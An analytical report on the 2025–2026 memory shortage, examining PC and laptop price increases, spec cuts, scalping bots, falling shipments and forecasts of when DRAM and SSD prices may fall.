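Dell was among the first large brands to raise prices. Odejide (2025), in *Dell raises PC prices by up to 20%*, reported in early December that Dell was about to raise PC prices by 15–20%. Lenovo was telling customers that all its current quotes would expire on New Year's Day and urging them to order before then. HP, Samsung and LG were reviewing prices for their 2026 models. This information came through TrendForce, not company announcements, and Odejide gives a percentage only for Dell.

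Smaller companies acted at about the same time. CyberPowerPC, which builds gaming PCs to order, announced that it would adjust the price of every system from 7 December, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Framework delists standalone memory to 'head off scalpers'* (2025). Notebookcheck's *Framework warns of further laptop price increases as DDR5 RAM costs surge* reports that Framework raised its memory prices by 50% early that month and again on 24 December.

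| Maker | When | Size of rise | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | December 2025 | 50% on memory, then $10 per GB | Suppliers' increases |
| CyberPowerPC | 7 December 2025 | All systems, no size given | Memory up 500%, SSDs up 100% |
| Dell | Reported December 2025 | 15–20% | DRAM costs |
| Samsung, LG | December 2025 | Reviewing 2026 prices | DRAM costs |
| Lenovo | 1 January 2026 | Old quotes expired, no size given | DRAM costs |
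| HP | By February 2026 | No size given | Memory costs |
| Apple | 25 June 2026 | $100 on one laptop, $300 on another (17–18%) | Memory and storage costs |
| Microsoft | 2026 | $500 on flagship Surface PCs | Memory shortage |
| Acer | Expected for October–December 2026 | 5–20% | Higher component costs arriving late |

Framework's percentage applies to memory alone, while Dell's and Acer's apply to whole computers. If memory makes up a tenth of a laptop's price, a 50% rise in memory prices adds only 5% to the laptop's price.

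CyberPowerPC's figure for memory looks too high for the market as a whole. Even in September 2026, the desktop memory kits in ComputerBase's German survey cost only 370% more than a year earlier. The company may have been describing particular modules, or may have meant that the price was five times as high.

Dell's increase was large for the costs of the time. Odejide mentions an estimated rise of up to 70% in DDR5 prices and 170% for some DRAM parts, and says memory makes up about 18% of the bill of materials of AI PCs. If 18% was the share before prices rose, a 70% increase would add 13% to the cost of parts and a 170% increase would add 31%. If parts make up two-thirds of the selling price, a PC maker would have to raise prices by 8% or 20% to recover the extra cost. Dell's 15–20% rise was therefore either a response to the steepest increases or partly an allowance for later ones. Contract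 prices nearly doubled in the following quarter, so an allowance would have been justified.

Apple didn't raise its laptop prices until 25 June, when the MacBook Pro went from $1,699 to $1,999 and the MacBook Neo, the budget laptop it had introduced in March, went from $599 to $699, with no change to the hardware, as Oreskovic reports. Investors had assumed that Apple's buying power would protect it, and the Nasdaq stock index fell by 1.4% that day. The two increases are almost the same percentage, but the Pro's is three times as large in dollars. If both reflected only higher costs, memory and storage must have added three times as much to the cost of the Pro as to that of the Neo. That is possible, since expensive laptops usually contain more of both, but Apple would also have raised prices by similar percentages if it were protecting its percentage margin.

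Microsoft raised the price of its flagship Surface PCs by $500, according to Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026* (2026). It also raised the price of its Xbox game console by $100–150 and stopped selling the 2-terabyte version.

Acer still expected PC prices to rise 5–20% in the last quarter of 2026, Ernicke reports, even though its chairman saw memory becoming easier to obtain and doubted that the shortage could last until 2030. These views are compatible because memory costs take months to affect the price of finished computers. Acer had stocked up on cheap parts, so it had more of that increase still to come than most makers.

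### Why large makers could wait

In November 2025, HP thought it could avoid price rises for another six months. Lenovo had enough memory for all of 2026 and expected this to give it an advantage over competitors. PC Gamer, which reports both claims, concluded that stockpiles or contracts with guaranteed prices were protecting the largest companies. Asus had only about two months' worth of memory at the time, so it seems unlikely that Lenovo had more than a year's supply in its warehouses. Suppliers had probably agreed to deliver much of Lenovo's memory later under contract.

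Framework was in a very different position. On 25 November, it said that it hadn't changed its memory prices, but that its suppliers' prices were rising substantially and it would probably have to raise its own. The 50% increase came within about two weeks, so whatever stock it had did not protect it for long.

Large PC makers can also offer memory makers more business. According to ICT Business, a news site, Apple, Dell and Lenovo use the scale of related businesses, such as phones and servers, to secure memory and squeeze out smaller competitors. A memory maker that fails to supply Lenovo's laptop division risks losing the company's server and phone orders too. Framework doesn't have this leverage because it doesn't order memory for servers or phones.

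Shipments in the second quarter of 2026 fit this account fairly well. The five largest makers together shipped 3.1% fewer PCs than a year earlier, while all other makers together shipped 10.5% fewer, according to figures Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) compiled for the market research firm IDC. But HP, the second largest, shipped 9.0% fewer, so size alone didn't protect a company's shipments.

Large makers didn't always delay price rises for as long as their memory stocks allowed. Lenovo let its old quotes expire only weeks after saying it had a year's supply of memory. If it had bought that memory cheaply, it didn't need to charge more in January to cover its costs. It may have based its prices on what replacing the memory would cost, or it may have seen that competitors were about to charge more and that it could do the same. Its stock would then have done more to protect its profits than to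 keep prices down for customers.

HP's six months also turned out to be shorter. On its February results call, HP's finance chief listed "taking pricing actions" among the company's measures, along with securing supply and changing product configurations. HP protected its margins that quarter, but with memory prices roughly doubling from one quarter to the next, it expected operating profit in its PC business to stay below its long-term range for the rest of the year.

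Apple held its prices for more than six months longer than CyberPowerPC, and it shipped 10.1% more computers in the second quarter, the only large gain among the top five makers. Holding prices while others raised theirs probably helped, but the MacBook Neo, a new laptop that was unusually cheap for Apple, probably helped at least as much.

### Framework's rises and its refund

Framework published more detail about its memory prices than most PC makers did. On 24 December it made its third price change in about two weeks, charging $10 per gigabyte for 8, 16 and 32 GB modules, or $160 for 16 GB, and slightly more per gigabyte for 48 GB. It based these prices on a weighted average of what it was paying suppliers. By March 2026, the price was $12–16 per gigabyte, or $192–256 for a 16 GB module.

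That 20–60% increase was far smaller than the first-quarter rise in contract prices, because Framework's older, cheaper modules held down the average cost it was charging.

In December, Framework was already sending customers elsewhere for cheaper memory modules, and it planned to link its online configurator to PCPartPicker, a site that compares component prices. A company trying to profit from its memory would be unlikely to do this. But Framework also had another motive, because each customer who brought their own module left one more for someone else.

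Framework cut its prices in 2026, against the market trend. According to Ernicke, it had bought a limited quantity of LPCAMM2 modules more cheaply, and it refunded the difference even to customers who had already received their laptops. Contract prices for conventional DRAM were still rising that quarter, so the cut was hardly a sign that memory was getting cheaper in general. LPCAMM2 is a new type of module that few laptops use, and one good offer can change a small company's average cost.

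Framework could have lowered the price only for new orders. Refunding earlier customers costs money, but buyers who expect to receive any later price cut have nothing to gain by waiting for one, which helps a company that takes pre-orders. Promising the same refunds would cost Dell or Lenovo far more, because their laptops are mostly sold through distributors and shops that have already paid for them.

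### How much more a laptop cost

In the last quarter of 2025, European shop prices showed little sign of the shortage. CONTEXT, a market research firm that tracks sales through distributors and shops, reported in *AI PC pricing hits a new low, but 2026 supply challenges loom* that the average price of an AI-capable laptop was €822, down 33% in a year. Cheaper models joining the category probably explain much of the fall, but memory costs had not yet raised shop prices enough to offset it.

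*RAM kostet viermal so viel wie vor einem Jahr* (Reich, 2026) reports that by October 2026, memory at the Swiss retailer Digitec Galaxus cost four times as much as a year earlier and SSDs more than twice as much, while laptop and desktop PC prices had risen less. The effect on laptop prices can be roughly estimated from the cost of parts. TrendForce puts DRAM and the SSD at about 15% of the cost of a laptop's parts in normal times. If DRAM accounts for 8 of those percentage points and the SSD for 7, quadrupling the price of DRAM and doubling that of the SSD makes the parts cost 31% more. If parts make up two-thirds of the selling price, a seller that added only this extra cost would raise the laptop's price by about 21%.

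CONTEXT's *European notebook revenues rise as premiumisation trend accelerates* (2026), a press release of 29 May, reports that the average selling price of laptops sold through European distributors rose by 11.4% in the second quarter of 2026, based on only the first six weeks. It also reports that revenue rose by 12% and unit sales fell by 3%, which together imply a price rise of about 15.5%. Either one of the three figures is wrong or they cover slightly different sales.

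Data for the full quarter support the higher figure. DIGITIMES's *European notebook revenue jumps 14.8% as unit sales fall* gives CONTEXT's later numbers, in which the average price rose 15.3% to €801 and unit sales fell 1%. Buyers were paying roughly €106 more per laptop than a year earlier.

The average price of laptops sold can rise without any laptop becoming more expensive, because buyers may choose better models or shops may stop offering cheap ones. For example, if one laptop costs €500 and another costs €1,000, the average rises when a larger share of buyers choose the second.

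| What changes | Share of sales going to the cheap model | Price of each model | Average price | Rise in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year earlier | 60% | €500 and €1,000 | €700 | |
| Only the mix | 50% | €500 and €1,000 | €750 | 7% |
| Only the prices | 60% | 15% higher | €805 | 15% |
| Both | 50% | 8% higher | €810 | 16% |

A modest shift towards expensive models could therefore account for half of the increase in Europe. CONTEXT found such a shift and says it helped to raise the average. But the cheap MacBook Neo, which made up a third of Apple's laptop sales in Europe by April, would have lowered the average.

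In India, the average tablet price rose by 15% in the second quarter while shipments of tablets under 20,000 rupees fell by 43%, according to the news agency IANS in *Global PC shipments declines 22.4 pc to 55.4 million units in Q3* (2026). The drop in cheap tablets would have raised the average even if prices had stayed the same.

Omdia's 20–40% avoids most of this problem because it compares similar product lines. Its figure is higher than CONTEXT's, which is puzzling because a shift towards expensive models should make the average price rise faster than the price of any given laptop. Timing probably explains part of the difference. European distributors stocked up in the first quarter, ahead of the expected increases, and would have spent some of the second quarter selling laptops bought at the old prices. Discounts, exchange rates and Omdia's worldwide coverage could explain more. An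 unchanged laptop probably cost around 20% more by mid-2026, with large differences between brands.

HP's costs allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise in parts costs sellers passed on to buyers. Memory and storage rose from 15–18% of its bill of materials in late 2025 to about 35% by June, which implies that the parts for one PC cost 26–31% more if the other parts' costs stayed the same. If the parts in the average European laptop had cost two-thirds of its €695 price, the extra cost would be €121–143. Buyers paid €106 more, or about 75–90% of that. The shift towards expensive models makes this estimate too high, while reductions in the amount of memory per laptop make it too low. The calculation also applies one American company's costs to all of Europe, so it shows little more than that sellers had by then passed on most of the increase, rather than several times as much.

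The data on business laptops is more detailed. CONTEXT's *The €800 Threshold* compares laptop prices in the second quarter of 2026 at European retail chains and at small and medium resellers, which mainly supply companies. The increases in euros are calculated from CONTEXT's averages and percentages.

| Seller | Average price | Rise in euros | Rise in per cent | Change in units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
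| Retail chains | €844 | €158 | 23% | –23% |
| Small and medium resellers | €948 | €151 | 19% | –1.4% |

The increases were almost identical in euros, although the resellers' laptops had been over €100 more expensive to begin with. This is what one would expect if sellers added their extra cost to the price and did not try to keep the same percentage margin.

CONTEXT attributes the difference in unit sales to the support and services that resellers include, which it says make companies more willing to accept higher prices. It advises retail chains to add software, on-site setup and longer warranties to laptops above €800. But if the chains had stopped stocking cheap models, their unit sales would also have fallen and their average price would have risen, even if customers cared no more about price than before.

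German figures suggest that revenue rose for reasons besides higher prices. Resellers' revenue from business laptops grew by 34% while the average price rose by 19%, so they must have sold about 13% more units. Companies were probably ordering ahead of further price increases or replacing computers after Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025. In German retail chains, unit sales fell by 24% while revenue rose by 4.4%, which implies an average price about 37% higher. Few models went up by that much, so cheap laptops had probably become a smaller part of what the chains sold.

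IDC forecast that the average selling price of a PC worldwide would rise 18.3% in 2026. That is close to the European figures and, like them, partly reflects a shift towards expensive models.

### Less memory for the same money

A PC maker can also lower a laptop's specifications instead of raising its price. *Notebook shipments expected to decline 13%* (Kao, 2026) quotes TrendForce's Boyce Fan, who described brands downgrading entry-level laptops and giving more attention to midrange and high-end ones to stay profitable.

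Memory was an obvious thing for makers to cut. 16 GB had become standard in laptops over the previous few years, and Microsoft requires that much for its Copilot+ PC label, which identifies computers that can run certain AI features locally. IT Reseller's *Comeback der 8-GB-Notebooks* (2026) reported in June that laptops with 8 GB were returning, citing makers at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, including Dell and Acer.

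Halving a laptop's memory saved its maker much more in 2026 than before. An 8 GB module uses four fewer 16 Gb chips than a 16 GB one. At the contract prices Cailianshe gives, those four chips cost about $35 in October 2025 and $192 in September 2026. At Counterpoint's average price for the third quarter of 2026, they cost about $122. A $900 laptop that kept its price but lost 8 GB had in effect become 14–21% more expensive. Surveys of average prices don't show this increase, because they record an unchanged $900.

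The loss is permanent in laptops with soldered memory, because their owners can't add more when prices fall.

At the other end of the range, the share of PCs with 64 GB of memory fell by 18% in a year, according to Liu (2026) in *PC's with 64GB of RAM plummet 18% as memory prices soar*. This is a relative fall, so a share of 10% would have become 8.2%. Liu used data from CPU-Z, a free program that identifies the parts in a computer, and also reported that the amount of memory in PCs was declining for the first time.

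Even so, the drop is surprisingly steep. Most people who bought 64 GB in 2024 still have it, so the share should change slowly. If owners replace a fifth of PCs each year, the share among new machines would have had to fall from 10% to 1% to produce this result. More likely, new machines are overrepresented because people tend to run CPU-Z just after building or buying a computer. CPU-Z users are also more interested in hardware than most people, and many have desktops, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary laptops.

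Liu also found that older DDR4 memory was making a comeback. Its price had risen much less than DDR5's, at least in German shops, so buyers had good reason to choose an older platform or keep using one.

### Bundles, bots and loose modules

Framework stopped selling memory modules on their own in November 2025. It wanted to keep scalpers from buying up its stock and to save the modules for customers ordering its DIY Edition, a laptop that buyers assemble themselves.

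Shops also sold memory in bundles with other parts. In June, Roach (2026) recommended these bundles in *The secret to building a PC during the RAMpocalypse are bundles* as a way for people building their own computers to deal with the shortage. That makes the bundles popular, but it doesn't mean shops refused to sell memory separately. Framework's rule was closer to a compulsory bundle than these offers were.

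The value of a bundle depends on what the buyer needs. If a shop charges $400 for memory and $300 for a processor, or $620 for the two together, someone who needs both saves $80, but someone who only wants memory and can't find it anywhere else pays an extra $220. Bundles also make it hard to tell what the memory costs, so price surveys that track single modules can miss some of what buyers pay.

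Scalpers used bots to watch for stock. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, described an operation that sent an online service over 50,000 requests an hour, an average of 550 for each memory listing. If both figures cover the same hour, the bots were checking each of about 90 listings every six or seven seconds. DataDome blocked more than 10 million of these requests, about eight days' worth at that rate.

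Bots later made up 91% of traffic to one unnamed retailer's DDR5 pages, according to DataDome's head of threat research, cited in Notebookcheck's *Scalping bots overwhelm DDR5 retailer, outnumber real humans 10 to 1*. BGR's *Researchers Claim That Scalper Bots Are Taking Over 90% Of Traffic* adds that bots had outnumbered humans six to one in March 2026.

These figures count visits to web pages, not attempts to buy. A bot that checks a page every few seconds produces hundreds of visits an hour without putting anything in a basket, while a person may visit once and buy. So the share of memory that went to scalpers could be far below 91%. Some of the bots may have belonged to price comparison sites or competing shops, which also check prices automatically. DataDome benefits commercially if the threat looks large, though its traffic measurements may still be accurate.

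Scalping mattered to laptop buyers mainly if they wanted to add memory themselves. It could also affect small system builders that buy from shops when their usual suppliers run out.

### Falling sales

TrendForce had expected laptop shipments to grow 1.7% in 2026, but by December 2025 it was forecasting a fall of 2.4%. It changed that to a fall of 9.4% in January and about 13% in June. In September, it went back to forecasting a 9.4% fall, partly because business demand was steady.

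Quarterly figures for all PCs soon looked much worse. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reported shipments of 62.7 million in the third quarter, down 20.1% from a year earlier. Gartner, another research firm, counted 55.4 million, down 22.4%, according to IANS. Kang's *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives Counterpoint's estimate of the decline, which lies between the other two. IDC's and Gartner's totals were about seven million apart in both years, so the two firms probably count different sets of machines.

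The firms disagree more about the cause. IDC emphasises early buying in the first half of the year, which left distributors with too much stock and too few customers by the third quarter. Gartner explicitly rejects excess inventory as a cause and points instead to higher prices, a lack of cheap models and PC makers saving scarce parts for more profitable ones.

Adding the second and third quarters together helps to separate these explanations, since a laptop shipped in June instead of August doesn't change the total. IDC's figures imply that shipments over the two quarters fell 12%, from about 150 million PCs in 2025 to 132 million in 2026. Early buying can explain much of why shipments fell by 3.8% in the second quarter but 20.1% in the third. It can't explain the whole 12% unless a great deal of buying had already moved into the first quarter, when shipments grew by only 3%. Gartner therefore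 seems right that high prices and missing models were reducing sales, and IDC seems right that early buying made the drop so sudden.

PC makers' shipments also include computers that distributors have not yet sold. Global laptop shipments rose 6.9% from the first quarter to the second, and DIGITIMES's *Taiwan notebook industry, 2Q 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to brands and sellers building up stock before costs rose further. In Omdia's June survey, more than half of the companies that sell computers to businesses said their customers were already delaying replacements until the market settled, and another 6% expected cancellations.

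IDC expected that distributors' worries about unsold computers might lead to promotions, though not to prices near 2025 levels. Schenker's November sale was one example, and a buyer who doesn't need a particular model could probably find others.

TrendForce's forecast of 9.4% now looks somewhat optimistic. It assumed that 53% of the year's laptops would ship in the first half. Based on DIGITIMES's growth rate, that means about 26 of every 100 laptops in the forecast would ship in the first quarter and 27 in the second. TrendForce later found that shipments fell by 15.8% in the third quarter, to about 23. To meet the forecast, shipments would have to rise by about 4% in the fourth quarter, to 24.

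Counterpoint instead expected PC shipments in the fourth quarter to be 27% lower than a year earlier, a larger fall than in the third. If shipments were about the same in the last two quarters of 2025, that forecast implies a drop of nearly 8% from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. If laptop shipments dropped by the same percentage, they would be down about 12% for the whole year, close to TrendForce's June forecast. TrendForce's September figure would be consistent with Counterpoint's only if shipments had been about 12% higher in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third.

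## How long the shortage and the high prices may last

Forecasts from the second half of 2026 put the end of the memory shortage anywhere from that autumn to after 2030. They conflict less than they seem to, because headlines often combine three events that could happen years apart: supply catching up with demand, prices no longer rising, and prices falling.

Prices can stop rising while memory is still scarce. Long-term agreements limit what many customers pay, so a memory maker can have more orders than chips without being able to charge more. Customers also buy less memory when it is expensive. A PC maker may cut a laptop from 16 GB to 8 GB, for example, but would go back to 16 GB if it could afford to. Prices fall only when memory makers have more to sell than customers will buy at the current price.

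### The forecasts compared

SK Hynix's forecast extends furthest. In October, the company expected "demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030", according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, was more cautious in August. He said nobody knew exactly how long the shortage would last, although the company expected it to continue until the end of 2030, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026). TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026) reports that the company thinks 2027 will be the worst year.

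Morales reported in September that Schenker expected supplies of both DRAM and NAND to stay tight through 2027 and beyond. Acer's chairman, Jason Chen, said that month that there was no general shortage and that he doubted one could last until 2030.

The market researcher Counterpoint expects smaller price rises through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices around the middle of the year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce, another market researcher, said in its outlook of 27 November that conventional DRAM prices may level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). GF Securities, a Chinese broker, expects the price of DRAM to halve in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start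 to fall in 2028*.

| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Shortage ends | Prices stop rising | Prices fall | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | October | After 2030 | No date | No date | Sells memory |
| Schenker | September | After 2027 | No date | No date | Sells laptops |
| Acer | September | No general shortage | No date | No date | Buys memory |
| Counterpoint | November | No date | Mid-2027 | No date | Sells research |
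| TrendForce | November | Eases in 2028 | Second half of 2027 | Early 2028 | Sells research |
| GF Securities | By 1 December | No date | 2027 | 2028 | Advises investors |

The three companies' forecasts suit their interests. SK Hynix's customers are more likely to sign long contracts if they fear a long shortage, and Schenker's are more likely to buy now. Acer gets better terms if memory makers think it can wait to buy.

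*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's view with that of the memory makers. Both expect supply to be tight in 2027, but they disagree about 2028 to 2030. Goldman Sachs also thinks 2027 may bring the tightest DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to a headline in 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Yet it sharply cut its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix shares because it was cautious about 2028.

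### How much SK Hynix has really sold

SK Hynix told investors in October that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) explains that this includes both signed contracts and purchases still under discussion. The signed contracts, with 14 customers, cover a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026) reports that SK Hynix plans to use the rest flexibly as the market changes. That leaves room for other buyers, though they may have to pay more than they would like.

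The company also said, in answer to a question about HBM, that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply. The figure is therefore weak evidence about laptop memory, and customers may also have inflated their requests.

The signed contracts are better evidence of lasting demand, since they usually run for five years and require deposits. But SK Hynix is allowing for the possibility that the shortage won't last until 2030. It will put up the shells of new factories early, open their clean rooms in stages, and install equipment as demand requires, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). This is a sensible precaution against a downturn, but it also lets the company prolong the shortage by adding equipment slowly.

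Investors also had doubts. SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9% on the day of these results but were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

### DRAM prices in 2027

On 18 November, TrendForce forecast how much the average price of general-purpose DRAM would rise in each quarter of 2027. EconoTimes gives the percentages, and the last column below shows the compounded increase.

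| Quarter | Forecast rise | Price, if the last quarter of 2026 is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1Q27 | 5–10% | 105–110 |
| 2Q27 | 3–8% | 108–119 |
| 3Q27 | 0–5% | 108–125 |
| 4Q27 | 0–5% | 108–131 |

Memory would therefore cost 8–31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026, though its price would be rising far more slowly. At Counterpoint's average price for the third quarter of 2026, the chips in 32 GB of memory cost about $486. If their price rises by 10–15% in the fourth quarter and then follows TrendForce's path, they will cost $44–173 more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

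The increase is larger between 2026 and 2027 as whole years, because memory was still much cheaper in early 2026. If prices stayed at their fourth-quarter 2026 level throughout 2027, a PC maker buying the same amount every quarter would pay about 27% more than in 2026. If prices followed TrendForce's forecast, it would pay 37–54% more. These estimates use the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges for 2026.

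TrendForce's revenue forecast roughly agrees. It expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). If shipments grow by about 25%, which is roughly what SK Hynix expects, the average price must rise by about 35%. The revenue forecast includes HBM, so the match needn't be exact.

Forecasts this far ahead have a poor record. Prices in the fourth quarter of 2025 rose several times as much as TrendForce had first forecast. Recent revisions have gone the other way. In July 2026, TrendForce still expected prices to keep climbing in 2027, while the bank UBS expected demand to outpace supply by 17 percentage points through that year, according to *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply* (Zafar, 2026).

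### When new factories will help

A memory factory takes two to three years to build, so companies can do little in 2027 beyond finishing and equipping plants they have already started. SK Hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, but intends to use it mainly for HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. Its first factory in Yongin is due to start adding output in 2027.

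SK Hynix planned to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, and considerably more in 2027. Any factory it started with the 2026 money would usually begin production in 2028 or 2029. This fits TrendForce's forecast that supply will catch up with demand in 2028 if growth in server shipments slows.

SK Hynix expected its DRAM shipments to grow by around 25% in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026). If the company makes 30% of the world's DRAM, measured in bits, that would raise world supply by 7–8%. The 30–50% fall in supply that Han's industry sources expected therefore can't apply to all customers. The sources were probably describing the supply left for smaller ones.

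SK Hynix argues that more factories won't necessarily increase supply, because HBM uses more production capacity and finer manufacturing processes add fewer bits than they used to. The effect on laptops depends on what the new factories make. The company has raised the price of HBM4 for 2027 and expects the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow. With HBM more profitable again, SK Hynix has less reason to move wafers back to PC memory.

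Chinese memory makers could change this. EconoTimes expects most of China's planned factory capacity to become available within two years, or by late 2028.

### Whether AI spending holds

SK Hynix expects the big cloud companies' capital spending to grow by more than 60% in 2027. In August, TrendForce had forecast growth of 50% and expected DRAM and NAND to take 68% of the total, up from 47% in 2026.

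These percentages imply that cloud companies would spend less on everything except memory in 2027, which is odd because memory is of no use without processors and buildings to house them. If cloud companies spend $100 in 2026, $47 goes on memory and $53 on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going on memory and $48 on everything else, 9% less than in 2026. Even with SK Hynix's growth of 60%, spending on everything else would fall by 3%. Cloud companies would probably have to spend more than this, buy less memory or pay less for it.

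By November, some buyers had become more cautious. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), a Japanese account of TrendForce's research, gives three reasons. The US midterm elections might slow the construction of data centres. Nvidia might change how it helps finance "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. And new US rules limit the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

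None of this had yet reduced total demand for DRAM, because North American cloud companies took the memory that some Chinese ones no longer wanted. This made the market more dependent on a few American buyers. Ganglani reports that the Bank of Korea estimated in October that South Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than forecast if large US technology companies cut infrastructure spending.

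### How stockpiles could bring prices down

Buying memory early stops making financial sense before prices start to fall, because holding it for a quarter costs roughly 5% of its purchase price, on the earlier estimate. TrendForce forecasts that prices will rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, which would cover that cost, and 3–8% in the second, which might. It expects rises of 0–5% in each of the third and fourth quarters, when a buyer would at best break even.

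From mid-2027, the main reason to hold extra memory would be fear of not getting enough. If that fear also faded, companies would use up their stockpiles, and their orders would fall by much more than their sales. A PC maker's memory orders can drop by more than half when its sales fall by 15%.

Cloud companies' stockpiles matter more because these companies buy more memory. Suppose customers who buy half of all DRAM hold four weeks' more than they need and use up the excess over six months. Their purchases would fall by about 15% and total demand by about 8%, even though they used as much memory as before. If supply stayed the same and the elasticity of demand were 0.2, as in the earlier example, the price would have to fall by about a third for other buyers to buy the unsold memory.

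In TrendForce's pessimistic scenario, server makers cut their purchases, companies throughout the supply chain reduce their stocks, and conventional DRAM prices start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027 instead of early 2028. They then fall faster in 2028.

Several things could soften the fall. Customers with long-term agreements would lose their deposits or have to renegotiate if they stopped buying. Memory makers could also rebuild their stocks. Samsung's DRAM stock was about half its usual size in January 2026, so it could store four to six weeks of production before its stock rose above the usual level. According to 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026), Kwak expects the next downturn to be a slow decline or a levelling off in demand, partly because AI memory is becoming less standardised. But DDR5 for laptops is still a standard product.

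*Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) predicted that long-term agreements would worsen the imbalance in 2027 as memory makers signed more of them. Apple and Samsung were reportedly close to a multiyear deal starting that year, which would leave less memory for companies without one. In a downturn, the agreements would instead favor those companies, because demand would fall only for memory not under contract. If half of all purchases were fixed by contract, an 8% fall in total demand would mean a 16% fall in the other half. Small PC makers that buy at close to spot prices would then see their costs fall first.

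### SSDs could become cheaper sooner

TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to stay level or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and to fall from the second quarter onwards. As recently as 30 July, it expected supply to loosen only in the second half of 2027, according to 第一财经's *集邦咨询：2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松 价格可能面临修正压力* (2026).

In September, Schenker warned that NAND would stay in short supply through 2027. That was already more pessimistic than TrendForce's forecast, and later events have made a shortage that long less likely. Chinese cloud companies, worried that they wouldn't get enough graphics processors, cut their SSD orders for 2027 by more than North American companies added. GeekRadar notes that demand for NAND also falls when PC and phone makers fit smaller drives, even if they sell as many devices.

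NAND supply may exceed demand in 2027. SK Hynix expects demand to grow by a high-teens percentage that year, while TrendForce expects supply to grow by 25–30%. If supply and demand were equal in 2026, supply would be 5–11% above demand in 2027, though any unmet demand left over from 2026 would absorb some of that surplus.

Cheaper SSDs wouldn't be enough to make laptops cheaper in early 2027. Memory and storage made up close to 40% of HP's parts costs by October 2026. If DRAM accounted for 28 percentage points of that and SSDs for 12, a 5–10% rise in DRAM prices would add 1.4–2.8% to the cost of parts, while a 5% fall in SSD prices would reduce it by only 0.6%.

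### Shop and spot prices in late 2026

In the United States, a 32 GB DDR5 kit cost about $675 on average in late November, and the price was still rising, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). That is $189 more than the chips cost at Counterpoint's third-quarter average, which seems plausible given assembly costs and sellers' margins. At the $48 per chip that Cailianshe reported for September, the chips alone would have cost $768, so most kits on sale must have contained cheaper chips.

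The spot market for consumer DRAM was weaker. TrendForce found that buyers were using up their stocks instead of replacing them, according to すまほん!!. Shop prices can keep rising even when traders buy less, because module makers are still replacing cheap chips with expensive ones. But weak spot buying is an early sign that some customers no longer expect to gain by stocking up.

### How far prices could fall

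GF Securities expects DRAM to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and fall to $8 in 2028. In its most extreme scenario, the price falls by up to 75%, to about $4. Cailianshe's contract price for October 2025 works out at $4.35 per gigabyte, so $8 would still be nearly twice the October 2025 price. DRAM would return to that level only in the extreme scenario.

GF Securities' peak price looks low beside TrendForce's forecast of a 10–15% rise in the fourth quarter of 2026. That rise would take Counterpoint's average from $15.20 per gigabyte in the third quarter to $16.70–17.50. GF Securities and Counterpoint may be measuring different products, but GF Securities seems to expect little further increase.

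If contract prices for memory start falling in early 2028, laptops containing the cheaper memory will probably reach shops a few months later. PC makers with large stocks of expensive memory will be slow to cut prices, but competitors with little stock could undercut them. Discounts could come earlier if PC makers and shops have too many unsold laptops, as they did in late 2026.
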